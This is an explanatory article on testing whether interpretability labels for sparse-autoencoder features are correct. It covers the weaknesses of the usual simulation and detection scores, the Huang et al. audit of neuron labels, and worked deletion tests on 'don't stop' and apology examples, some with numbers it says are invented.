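# Deletion tests and confusable negatives: checking whether a feature's label is right

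## What a feature label claims, and why its usual score does not test it

Deletion tests and confusable negatives are two methods for checking the short descriptions that researchers attach to a language model's internal units. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks turn input into output, break a network's internal activity into units called features. They then use a second language model to generate a label for each feature, a phrase describing what the feature responds to. Some collections hold millions of features, too many to inspect by hand, so later users often know little about a feature besides its label.

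A deletion test removes the words that should make a feature fire if its label is right, and measures how far the feature's activation falls. A confusable-negative test uses texts that resemble the label's concept but lack it, and checks whether the feature stays inactive, as it should if the label is right. Researchers already score most labels, but the score depends on which texts they use, and the usual texts leave much of what a label implies untested.

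### Features and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called the activation vector. The individual entries in this list, called neurons, are poor units to study because many of them respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. According to one hypothesis, superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that runs across many neurons.

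A feature, in this sense, is a direction. Bricken and colleagues write the activation vector $x$ as a weighted sum of directions:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $b$ is a constant, and $f_i(x)$ is the feature's activation, the amount of that direction present at the token. A feature fires on a token when its activation there is above zero.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such directions from examples. Its encoder turns $x$ into a list of feature activations and sets every negative value to zero. Its decoder multiplies each activation by its direction and adds up the results to get $\hat{x}$, a copy of the original vector. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, train the autoencoder to minimise

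$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c\rVert_1$$

where $c$ is the list of activations. The first term penalises a bad copy. The second penalises the sum of the activations and so pushes most of them to zero, with $\alpha$ setting the balance. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the second term and kept only the $k$ largest activations at each token, and with that method trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. Training rewards accurate and sparse copies and nothing else. A finished feature therefore comes without a name, and someone has to work out afterwards what it responds to.

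### How a feature gets its label and its score

To label a feature, researchers usually run the model over a large body of text, record where the feature fires, and show some of those contexts to a language model, the explainer, which writes the label. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) developed this procedure for neurons at OpenAI, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. According to *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), it has since become standard for both neurons and SAE features. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, that the OpenAI team ran 50,000 texts through the model and gave the explainer the 20 that activated the neuron most strongly.

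Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version for SAEs. They collect activations over 10 million tokens of web text and show the explainer 40 contexts of 32 tokens each, with markers around the firing tokens and the activation strengths listed below. They ask the explainer for a short description of what the examples have in common. The resulting labels vary a good deal in how specific they are. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, print the labels "legal terms and court case references" and "actions performed by a subject or object."

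In simulation scoring, the method of Bills and colleagues, a language model receives the label and a text and predicts the feature's activation at every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations over all tokens of all the scoring texts. Correlation does not depend on scale, so a simulator that predicts every activation at twice its true size still gets a perfect score. Most features are inactive on almost any random text, so a purely random sample would contain hardly any activation to predict. Researchers therefore commonly combine the texts with the strongest activation with a few random ones, a scheme they call top-and-random.

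Simulation is expensive, and Paulo and colleagues added cheaper methods. In detection, a judge, which is again a language model, reads the label and a whole text and answers whether the feature fires anywhere in it. Fuzzing works at the level of tokens: the judge sees a text with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. For both, a common measure is balanced accuracy,

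$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of firing contexts judged "yes"} + \text{share of silent contexts judged "no"}\right)$$

which gives 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a judge that makes no mistakes. The benchmark suite SAEBench, as *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes it, uses the plain share of held-out texts on which the judge's prediction is right.

These methods are based on the view that a label should work as a classifier, separating the contexts where the feature fires from those where it does not. Paulo and colleagues state this view most directly. The demand is reasonable, but a classifier's accuracy always depends on the cases it has to classify.

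### Three claims in one label

In a July 2024 blog post, EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open-source AI tools, gives the simple example of a feature that fires on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". The example has a real precedent in the OpenAI paper, which credits co-author Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and being the first to notice that the labels were too broad. Gao and colleagues later described it as a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop".

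Two wrong labels come to mind for EleutherAI's version. "The word stop" is too broad, because the feature is silent on "bus stop". "Stop after don't" is too narrow, because the feature also fires on "won't stop". To see what exactly is wrong with each, it helps to take a label apart into the claims it makes:

- The feature fires on all instances of the concept. The share of instances on which it does fire is its coverage.
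- The feature fires only on instances of the concept.
- The feature fires because of the evidence the label cites, that is, the words or passage that the label picks out.

The claims about "all" and "only" correspond to precision and recall, the two standard measures for a classifier. Precision is the share of the label's positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of the feature's firings that the label predicts.

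| Label | Fires on all instances? | Fires only on instances? | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the word stop" | No, silent on "bus stop" | Yes | Low | High |
| "stop after don't" | Yes | No, fires on "won't stop" too | High | Low |
| "stop after don't or won't" | Yes | Yes | High | High |

Precision and recall here describe the label as a predictor of the feature. A reader who thinks of the feature as a detector of the concept will expect the two terms to be swapped. Low precision here means that the feature has low coverage, because it misses many instances of the concept.

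The claim about cause needs a different kind of evidence. Suppose that the phrase "don't stop" occurs mostly in song lyrics and pep talks. An explainer given twenty such contexts might write "encouragement to keep going". The label could have high precision and high recall on that body of text even if the feature fires on the two words whatever the tone. As long as the tone and the words occur together, counting agreements between label and feature cannot show which of them causes the activation. Somebody has to change one, keep the other, and measure the activation again. In a summary under the same title as the 2023 paper, OpenAI acknowledged that even labels with high scores could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, "since they are simply describing a correlation."

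A label is causally grounded when the evidence it names makes the feature fire. It is discriminatively grounded when it separates the contexts on which the feature fires from similar contexts on which it does not. A label can have either property without the other. "The word stop" is causally grounded, since the feature no longer fires when "stop" is deleted from "don't stop", but it does not separate "don't stop" from "bus stop". The label about encouragement might separate those two phrases reliably even if the tone it names contributes nothing to the activation.

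### What makes a feature fire, and what the firing does

"Causally grounded" refers only to the causal link from the text to the activation. Another link runs from the activation to the model's output. Bricken and colleagues list the two separately among their criteria for a good set of features, which should let researchers interpret both the conditions under which a feature is active and its effects on later layers.

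Sometimes the text a feature fires on matches its effect on the output. Cunningham and colleagues examined a feature that fires mostly on apostrophes. When they removed it from the network's internal activity, the model's prediction of "s" as the next token fell the most, as one would expect of a feature that helps the model write "let's" or a possessive. In other cases, it is hard to tell a feature's effect from the text it fires on. EleutherAI found a feature in the small language model Pythia that fires on assorted function words and punctuation marks with no visible pattern, but clearly promotes "she", "her" and "herself". Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that causes a model to write words related to reputation but has no simple description in terms of the input.

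A label can predict what activates a feature or what the feature contributes to the generated text. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, calls the first kind of description input-oriented and the second output-oriented. Deletion tests and confusable negatives check input-oriented labels, so a label could pass both even if the feature has no noticeable influence on what the model writes.

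### Why a label that is too broad scores well

The detection test EleutherAI set up in 2024 uses fifty contexts where the feature fires, five from each of ten bands of activation strength, and twenty drawn at random from texts where it does not fire. Suppose the label is "the word stop" and all fifty firing contexts contain that word. The judge correctly answers "yes" to all fifty. Most likely none of the other twenty contains the word, so the judge correctly answers "no" to each. The label gets a perfect or nearly perfect score, even though it wrongly predicts that the feature fires on "stop" in "bus stop" and "full stop".

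"Stop after don't" scores worse on the same test because some of the fifty firing contexts contain "won't stop", and a judge that follows the label will reject them. Paulo and colleagues report a real example of this loss, in which the explainer labelled one feature twice. Given only the contexts with the strongest activation, it described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. Given contexts from the whole range of activation, it added colloquial uses such as "buff" and the name "Buffy". The narrow label had an accuracy of 0.74 in detection and 0.80 in fuzzing, while the wider one had 0.93 and 0.95.

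So the usual test penalizes labels that are too narrow but tends not to penalize those that are too broad. Gao and colleagues point out that a label covering all instances of "stop" gets a high simulation score for a "don't stop" neuron, and they expect the problem to grow as autoencoders get larger and their features more specific. EleutherAI acknowledges a similar bias in detection and fuzzing, and calls random counterexamples "a weak signal for precision." Paulo and colleagues explain that most features are active in less than 0.1% of the data, so random silent contexts are very diverse and seldom contain a given token. Such contexts cannot show whether a feature fires on a token in general or only in a particular setting. As a possible remedy, the researchers propose close negatives, which are silent contexts that resemble the firing ones.

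These scores are still useful. When Paulo and colleagues gave the judge a randomly chosen label in place of the feature's own, the median detection score was 0.51, close to chance, against about 0.74 for the real labels. Detection scores also correlate at 0.59 with human ratings of how well a label fits its contexts. A good score is decent evidence that a label is roughly right, but not that its exact wording is correct. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly rate correct predictions on unseen positive and negative examples as moderate support for a label, and reserve "stronger" for tests with hard negatives and counterexamples.

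A judge can also score well without using the label, because of how the scoring items are built. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs for 500 features of GPT-2 small, all stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features and their labels. The site cuts its firing examples to 17 tokens around the point of strongest activation, and in 91.3% of them the peak falls on the middle token. Chen wrote a rule that ignores the label and the text and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had judged the same items using the label.

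The exact size of that gap is uncertain because Neuronpedia does not store the marks, and Chen had to rebuild them from what was probably the right version of the site's code. With randomly placed marks on the silent examples, the rule scores 0.880, and its lead over the judges is no longer statistically clear. In the few items where the pattern pointed to the wrong answer, the judges did not appear to follow it. The finding is a warning about the items more than about the judges, because a high score on these items does not require a good label, or any label at all.

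Simulation has a comparable weakness. In OpenAI's scoring files, the texts that activate each neuron most strongly come first. A rule that predicts activity on the first five texts reaches a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4 using the labels, although Chen chose this rule after seeing the data. He advises reporting every score next to that of the best rule that doesn't use the label, and repeating the scoring with labels shuffled between features.

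### An early audit: 300 neurons with excellent scores

OpenAI reported labelling all 307,200 neurons of the language model GPT-2 XL. Most of the labels scored poorly, but more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI took to mean that, according to GPT-4, the label accounts for most of the neuron's strongest activation. Within months of the OpenAI paper, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) ran the first large check of high-scoring labels in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They counted about 1,700 neurons with such labels and drew 300 of them at random.

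To test a label they first had to decide what it means, and they chose to read it as a set of strings. "Years between 2000 and 2003" becomes the set that contains "2000", "2001", "2002", "2003" and, strictly speaking, an endless supply of paraphrases such as "the year before 2002", which they leave out in practice. The label then amounts to the claim that the neuron's activation $a(q)$ is above zero for every string $q$ in the set and for no string outside it. With $S_E$ for the set that belongs to label $E$, and $Q$ for the collection of test strings, the two measures are

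$$\text{Precision} = \frac{|\{q \in Q : q \in S_E,\ a(q)>0\}|}{|\{q \in Q : q \in S_E\}|} \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{|\{q \in Q : q \in S_E,\ a(q)>0\}|}{|\{q \in Q : a(q)>0\}|}$$

Each measure needs its own test sentences. For precision, the team had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and write a sentence using each. For recall, they searched a large body of text for passages on which the neuron fires and had GPT-3.5 decide whether each passage fits the label. They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid, and threw out the wrong and ambiguous ones.

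On average, the 300 labels had a precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50, and an F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two) of 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons scored 0.00, so the labels did carry information. But roughly a third of the strings that should have made a neuron fire, according to its label, did not, and half of the strings that did make it fire were not covered by the label. The correlation between F1 and the original GPT-4 score was -0.1, so within this group, labels with higher original scores were not better.

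There are three reasons for caution about these numbers. All 300 labels had original scores between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation within that narrow range is weak evidence of whether the score can separate good labels from terrible ones. Huang and colleagues also count any activation above zero as firing, while the explainer had seen only the strongest activations, so part of the shortfall in recall comes from weak activations that the label was never meant to cover. Finally, the figures come from neurons and do not carry over directly to SAE features. In most of the recall errors, the neuron fired on a second, coherent concept unrelated to its label, a defect that SAEs are supposed to reduce.

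Many labels are also vague. More than 30% of the labels in OpenAI's collection contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" includes lasagne. Anyone who turns such a label into a set of strings has to decide what it covers, and the precision depends on that decision.

Individual neurons show what the averages conceal. One had the label "days of the week". It stayed silent on days that did not follow the word "on", and it fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they did. The label cites the names of the days, and the short word in front of them, which it leaves out, seems to do part of the work. For another neuron, with the label "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", the team wrote pairs of sentences that differ in one adjective, such as a pandemic with a "negligible" or a "drastic" impact on the economy. The neuron fired about equally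 on both. These pairs come close to a test of cause, because they alter the cited evidence and leave the rest of the sentence alone. The main figures do not rest on edits of that kind: precision and recall record where a neuron fires and leave open why. (Whether the neurons influence the model's output was the subject of a separate set of experiments.)

Huang and colleagues also explain how a label can combine a precision of 0.50 with a perfect original score. Imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the label "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is false. GPT-4's score rests on ten texts, the five with the strongest activation and five random ones. The five strongest all contain "2000", and the label predicts them correctly. Only a random text that contains "2001" could expose the error. If n% of all texts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is

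$$1-(1-n\%)^5 \approx 5n\%$$

With one text in a thousand, the chance is about 0.5%, so in the other 99.5% of cases the false half of the label does not lower the score.

It might seem that a larger random sample would solve the problem, and a hundred random texts do raise the chance of meeting "2001" to about 9.5%. But a single mistake among a hundred silent texts lowers the balanced accuracy by only half a percentage point. In general, if a share $p$ of the silent texts contains "2001" and the judge makes no other mistakes, the expected balanced accuracy is

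$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1+(1-p)\big) = 1-\tfrac{p}{2}$$

This formula does not depend on the number of texts, so for $p = 0.001$ the label's expected score is 0.9995 whether the judge reads five random texts or five thousand. Huang and colleagues get a different result because they draw their test strings from the label itself. Half of those strings are "2001", the neuron does not activate on any of them, and the precision is 0.50.

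## Running a deletion test

A deletion test can show why a feature fires, which precision and recall cannot. If a feature fires because of an apology, deleting the apology should stop it from firing, but deleting a different phrase of the same length should not.

The deletion test comes from work on text classifiers. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) collected seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for the right answer. They also proposed deleting the evidence a classifier gives for its answer and measuring how far its confidence falls. To test a feature's label, we instead delete the text that fits the label and measure how far the feature's activation falls.

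### The procedure

1. Pick held-out contexts on which the feature fires, meaning texts that the explainer did not see when it wrote the label.
2. Give the label and each text to someone who cannot see the activations, and have them mark the cited evidence.
3. Edit that evidence out of the text.
4. Run the model on the edited text and record the feature's activation again.
5. Make the same kind of edit to comparable text that the label does not cite (the control deletions), and compare the two falls in activation.

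The contexts should cover a range of activation strengths, as in EleutherAI's detection test, but proportional losses are unreliable when activations are very weak. A fall from 0.10 to 0.05 counts as a loss of one half, although it may be little more than noise. It is safer to set a minimum activation before looking at any results.

The marker in the second step can be a person or a language model. A marker who knows that the feature peaks on a certain word will be tempted to mark that word even if the label doesn't cite it, and the test would then check the marker's guess instead of the label. People also disagree about what counts as evidence. In six of the ERASER datasets, agreement between annotators ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so it is worth having two markers for at least some of the contexts.

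Markers also need to mark all of the evidence. DeYoung and colleagues point out that a passage can be enough to support a judgement without containing all the evidence for it. A film review might contain five harsh sentences, any one of which shows that the reviewer disliked the film. If the marker stops after the first, the other four remain in the text and may keep the feature active. If the marker finds nothing to mark, the context should stay in the results as a firing that the label does not explain, because replacing it with an easier one would make the label look more accurate than it is.

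For the fourth step, the tester has to run the whole edited text through the model from the first token and read the same feature at the same layer. Lamsiyah and colleagues list null edits, which change nothing, among the checks for experiments that alter a feature inside the model. The check also works for text, where running the unedited text through the same code should return the original activation.

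Control deletions are necessary because almost any cut can lower an activation. A cut can damage the sentence, and the tester has picked contexts where the feature was active, so the activation has more room to fall than to rise. A good control has the same number of tokens as the cited evidence, is a similar kind of phrase, and lies about as far from the token on which the feature fires. Several controls per context are better than one, because a single control may happen to remove a word that matters.

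### Four ways to take the evidence out

Consider a feature labelled "apologies" and the sentence "The parcel that you ordered online arrived late, for which we apologise, and we will refund the postage." The marker picks out "for which we apologise".

Plain deletion removes the phrase and its comma without adding any text that could affect the activation. It is the right choice when the sentence stays grammatical without the evidence, as it does here. Deleting a verb or a noun often breaks the sentence, and the effects of the broken grammar then mix with those of the missing evidence.

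Masking replaces each token of the evidence with a placeholder, which preserves the text's length and the position of every other word. This suits models trained with such placeholders, such as BERT, an older language model trained to fill in hidden words. *Behind the [MASK]* (Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde, 2026) used masking to test BERT-based classifiers that look for signs of dementia in speech transcripts. Models trained only to predict the next token usually have no such placeholder, and they might react to a row of underscores because it is unusual text.

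A neutral substitute keeps the length and grammar of the sentence. For example, "as you may know" could replace "for which we apologise". Substitution is the best choice for single words that the sentence needs, and for evidence on which the feature itself fires. However, no substitute is completely neutral. If "as you may know" also activated the feature, the fall in activation would look too small, so it makes sense to try two or three substitutes.

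Some labels cite something that no single phrase contains, such as an apologetic tone or a line of argument. These call for a minimal rewrite, in which a person or a language model changes as little as possible while removing the concept. Someone then has to check that the rewrite really is minimal. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) offers two measures for this. One is closeness,

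$$1-\frac{\text{editdistance}(x,x')}{\max(|x|,|x'|)}$$

where $x$ is the original, $x'$ the rewrite, and the edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one into the other. The second is the share of the edits that fall on evidence people have marked.

The two measures can differ, as in an example from *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding misleading shortcuts in text classifiers. The classifier decides whether one statement contradicts another, and it has a feature whose description is about contrasting extreme words such as "always" and "never". The rewrite drops the word "all" from two claims about temples in Nepal and preserves the contradiction. It makes six word edits to the first statement, which originally had 30 words, so the closeness is 0.80. But if "all" is the evidence, only two of the six edits remove evidence. The other four delete "the" twice,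 change "but" to "and", and change "and" to "while".

The same rewrite also removed four related features at once. That is a success when the goal is to remove shortcuts, but in a deletion test it would be hard to tell which of the changes had lowered the activation. The natural control is a second rewrite that makes about as many edits but keeps the concept.

### The drop and the excess drop

Let $a(\text{original})$ be the feature's activation on the original text and $a(\text{edited})$ its activation after the edit. The relative drop is

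$$D = 1-\frac{a(\text{edited})}{a(\text{original})}$$

A drop of 0 means that the edit changed nothing, and a drop of 1 means that the feature has become silent. If the activation rises, $D$ is negative. The excess drop subtracts the average drop from the control deletions in the same context:

$$D_{\text{excess}} = D_{\text{cited}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} D_{\text{control},k}$$

where $K$ is the number of controls.

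Here is the parcel sentence with invented numbers. The feature fires most strongly on "refund", with an activation of 8.0. Without "for which we apologise", the activation on "refund" is 1.2. As a control, the tester deletes "that you ordered online", which also has four words and also comes before "refund", and the activation is 6.8. Then

$$D_{\text{cited}} = 1-\frac{1.2}{8.0}=0.85 \qquad D_{\text{control}} = 1-\frac{6.8}{8.0}=0.15 \qquad D_{\text{excess}} = 0.85-0.15=0.70$$

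Deleting the apology therefore removes an additional 70% of the original activation compared with a control deletion of the same size. If the control had also reduced the activation to 1.2, the excess drop would be zero, and the 0.85 drop would not be evidence that the feature responds to apologies.

The drop is a close relative of the first of two measures in ERASER. If $m(x)$ is the probability that a classifier gives to its answer for text $x$, and $r$ is the evidence, then

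$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)-m(x\setminus r) \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)-m(r)$$

Here $x\setminus r$ is the text without the evidence, and $m(r)$ is the probability the classifier assigns to the same answer when it sees only the evidence. Good evidence has high comprehensiveness, because the classifier loses confidence without it, and a low sufficiency score, because the classifier is nearly as confident with the evidence alone as with the full text. $D$ is comprehensiveness computed with activations instead of probabilities, then divided by the original activation. We divide because activations, unlike probabilities, have no common scale, so 8.0 may be a strong activation for one feature and a weak one for another.

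Sufficiency can also be measured for features. The tester deletes everything except the cited evidence and calculates $1-a(\text{evidence alone})/a(\text{original})$. A value near zero means that the evidence alone is enough to make the feature fire. This works only if the remaining text contains a token on which the feature can still fire, and in the parcel example "refund" would be deleted.

### What the controls add

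ERASER already included a kind of control for methods that score every word by its importance. DeYoung and colleagues deleted the top-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaged the falls in probability, then repeated this with random scores, averaging over ten runs. On film reviews, the words chosen by LIME, a method that estimates importance by varying the input, gave an average fall of 0.187, compared with 0.058 for random words. On a fact-checking dataset, the words with the highest attention weights gave an average fall of 0.037, so deleting them had little more effect than deleting random words, which gave 0.034.

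Not every later study includes this comparison. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, trained a model that flags unsafe prompts and lists the phrases on which it bases its decision. They took prompts that it had correctly flagged, deleted the listed phrases and ran it again. The average probability of "unsafe" started at 0.99 and fell by between 0.44 and 0.81, depending on the training and test data. The falls were large and grew as the researchers deleted more of the phrases. But the paper gives no figure for deleting other phrases of the same length, and a probability of 0.99 has almost no room to rise. Some of the fall may therefore come from damage to the prompts, and the published numbers are not enough to tell how much.

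Shen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran matched controls in *CogniRoute*. CogniRoute is a model that answers questions about social situations in video clips with sound. Each clip in the benchmark has an annotation marking when the decisive evidence occurs. The researchers removed all sound and video within half a second either side of that moment and left the question unchanged. For the control, they removed a window of the same length from elsewhere in the clip, and averaged the results over five random windows per clip.

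| Input | Accuracy | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Full clip | 59.38% | – |
| Random window removed | 56.13% | 3.25 |
| Evidence window removed | 46.63% | 12.75 |

The two falls differ by 9.5 points overall, and by 8.7 to 11.3 points in each of the four question categories. Removing a random second causes a fall about a quarter as large as the 12.75 points, so without the control one would attribute too much of the fall to the evidence. The controls match the evidence in length but perhaps not in content, since a random second may show people sitting quietly while the annotated one shows a gesture or a laugh. The result is also less surprising because Shen and colleagues had rewarded the model during training for attending to the annotated moment.

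This experiment shows that the model needs a certain part of the clip to answer correctly, but it does not involve any internal unit or label. To test a feature's label, one would measure the feature's activation on the same clips with and without the evidence that the label cites.

### Text after the firing token cannot matter

Most current language models process text from left to right, so the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. If a feature fires on the word "stop" in "Don't stop, you can do it!", the words "you can do it" cannot have contributed to its activation there.

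An explainer can easily get this wrong. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) crops each document to a short snippet centred on the token with the highest activation, and other labelling methods do something similar. Roughly half of such a snippet comes after the peak. An explainer that reads the whole snippet may write "encouragement to keep going" largely because of these later words, which had no influence on the peak. A marker who follows this label will mark "you can do it", and deleting that phrase will leave the activation on "stop" unchanged.

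If the tester measures at the peak, that zero means the marked words do not cause this activation. The words could still affect the feature if it also fires at later tokens, so it is worth recording the activation at every token.

In a model where activations depend only on the current and earlier tokens, a control deletion after the peak token always produces a drop of zero there. If half of the controls come after the peak token, the average control drop is half of what it should be, and the excess drop comes out too high. All controls should therefore come from text before the peak token. One deletion after it is still useful for testing the code, because any change in the activation beyond rounding error points to a bug. None of this applies to BERT, where activations also depend on later tokens.

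### When the feature fires on the evidence itself

In the parcel example, the feature fires on "refund", and the apology comes earlier. But a feature often fires on the word its label cites. When the tester deletes that word, the place where the activation was measured disappears too, so there is no second number to put into the formula.

A common way round this is to use the highest activation anywhere in the text,

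$$a(x)=\max_t a_t(x)$$

where $a_t(x)$ is the activation at token $t$. Dugan and colleagues summarise each feature over a document in this way. The drop then has a value even when the firing token is gone, but its meaning has changed. It now compares the old peak with the strongest activation in the rest of the text. If the feature fires on only one word, deleting that word will bring the maximum close to zero, and every label that picks out the word correctly predicts the fall. "The word stop", "verbs" and "encouragement to keep going" would all pass. Controls do not help, because they leave the firing token in place and so never remove the peak.

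The maximum can also hide a real effect. If the text contains "don't stop" twice and the marker finds only one of them, the other keeps the maximum high, so the drop is close to zero. A deletion to the right of the peak also cannot lower the peak, so the maximum can only stay the same or rise.

Substitution avoids most of these problems. The tester replaces "stop" with another verb and measures the activation on the new verb, taking the highest value if the verb consists of several tokens. The sentence still has a word in that place and is still grammatical, so the change in activation shows whether the particular word matters. If the label cites more than the firing token, the tester can instead keep that token and delete only the other text the label cites.

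### The test applied to "don't stop"

This example uses the feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", and the sentence "The old station is closed right now, and the buses don't stop here after midnight." The label is "stop after don't", so the marker selects both "don't" and "stop". The activations in the table are again invented.

| Edit | Where to measure | Activation | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
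| None | "stop" | 8.0 | – |
| Delete "stop" | Maximum over the text | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| Replace "stop" with "wait" | "wait" | 0.8 | 0.90 |
| Delete "don't" | "stop" | 0.8 | 0.90 |
| Replace "don't" with "won't" | "stop" | 7.6 | 0.05 |
| Control: delete "right now" | "stop" | 7.2 | 0.10 |
| Control: replace "right now" with "this week" | "stop" | 7.6 | 0.05 |
| Delete "after midnight" | "stop" | 8.0 | 0.00 |

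Deleting "stop" produces the largest drop in activation but is the least informative test, because it removes the only word on which the feature could fire. Replacing "stop" with "wait" is more informative because the sentence still has a verb after "don't". Activation still falls by 90%, compared with 5% for the control substitution, which leaves an excess drop of 85 percentage points. The word "stop" therefore matters, and a label such as "verbs after don't" would be wrong.

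Plain deletion works well for "don't" because it leaves a good sentence, "The buses stop here after midnight", in which "stop" can still be measured. "Right now" is a suitable control because it comes before "stop", the sentence can do without it, and it has two tokens, as "don't" does in many models. The excess drop is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. The last row of the table can't serve as a control because "after midnight" follows "stop", so its drop had to be zero.

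Both words in the label have now passed, so the label is causally grounded in this sentence. Substituting "won't" shows that the label is too narrow, which deletion could not show. The activation barely changes, and the excess drop is 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.

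## What a deletion result can and cannot show

In the bus sentence, deleting "don't" lowered the feature's activation far more than the control deletion did. This supports the claim that the feature depended on "don't" in that sentence. If the same thing happens in 40 of 50 held-out contexts, the claim holds for those 40 and probably for a similar share of other contexts from the same source. The result doesn't show which property of "don't" the feature responds to, and it provides no evidence about texts where the feature doesn't activate.

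### Necessary, sufficient, and the trouble with words

A deletion test shows whether evidence is necessary in a context, meaning that the feature stops activating without it. It doesn't show whether the evidence is sufficient, meaning that adding it to other text activates the feature. "Don't" is necessary in the bus sentence but not sufficient, since "the buses don't wait here" hardly activates the feature. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes the opposite test, which inserts a feature's most activating tokens into unrelated text and measures how much the activation rises.

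Even when a deletion test clearly shows that a feature needs a word to fire, it doesn't show which concept the feature represents, because deleting the word removes its form and its meaning together. If deleting "stop" from "don't stop" lowers the feature's activation, the labels "the word stop" and "verbs about ending something" both predict the drop, so both pass. The first label is too broad because it also covers "bus stop", where the feature doesn't fire. A deletion test can't reveal this error because it only starts from contexts where the feature fires.

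Substitution can partly separate form from meaning. If replacing "stop" with "quit" leaves the activation high, the feature does not depend on the word "stop". If the activation drops sharply, the word itself probably matters, though "quit" also differs from "stop" in tone and typical use. The reverse comparison needs confusable negatives, which are contexts that keep the cue but lack the concept.

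### When a correct label fails

A correct label can fail a deletion test because the text contains the same evidence twice. Suppose a feature responds to apologies and has an activation of 8.0 on "refund" in this email: "We are sorry about your order. The parcel arrived late, for which we apologise, and we will refund the postage." Deleting only the first apology lowers the activation to 7.6, a drop of 5%, and deleting only the second lowers it to 7.2, a drop of 10%. Judged by these drops alone, neither apology appears to matter, but deleting both lowers the activation to 1.2, a drop of 85%.

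The remedy is joint deletion, which removes all the cited evidence at once. Comparing it with the single deletions also shows how two pieces of evidence, A and B, work together:

$$I = D_{AB} - D_A - D_B$$

Here $D_{AB}$ is the drop after deleting both. In the email, $I = 0.85 - 0.05 - 0.10 = 0.70$. The table gives the values for some idealised cases.

| How A and B affect the feature | $D_A$ | $D_B$ | $D_{AB}$ | $I$ |
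|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Each contributes half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| The feature needs both | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Neither matters | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The control for a joint deletion has to remove the same number of uncited phrases together, matched in length. Otherwise the larger drop may only reflect the amount of text removed.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how much single deletions can miss. They asked four models questions about long documents that state the same fact in several places, often once in a chart and once in a sentence. When they masked only the place that the benchmark lists as the source, 76% to 94% of the correct answers survived. When they masked every copy they had identified, 20% to 53% survived. In 41% to 56% of cases, the answer survived the first mask but not the second, so testing the listed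 place alone would have made it look unnecessary. Random masks of the same area changed only 4% to 10% of answers. These percentages are rough because they are based on only 25 to 32 correct answers per model.

The same experiments show that joint deletion can remove too much. A simple rule that masked every block containing the key number or phrase removed the answers effectively, but only 27% of the additional blocks it masked were real copies. It masked three times as much area as a method that checked each candidate first. Similarly, a tester who deletes every "sorry" from an email would also delete the one in "the sorry state of the building", which is not an apology.

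In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) report a related result for questions that draw on two supporting passages. Removing both passages harmed the answers far more than removing either one alone. But Lei and Liu (2026) point out in *SELD* that this experiment did not control for prompt length, so part of the additional harm may come from removing more text.

Joint deletion also leaves open which copy the model used. Yuan and colleagues argue that no combination of masks can settle this when two sentences state the same fact. *Cited but Unused* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with claims that may come from either a supplied passage or the model's memory. Removing the passage and measuring the fall in the claim's likelihood distinguished the two sources with an AUROC of 0.541 to 0.667 across six models. AUROC is the chance that the method ranks a random positive case above a random negative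 one, so guessing scores 0.5. This matters less for a label, because "apologies" is right whichever apology made the feature fire.

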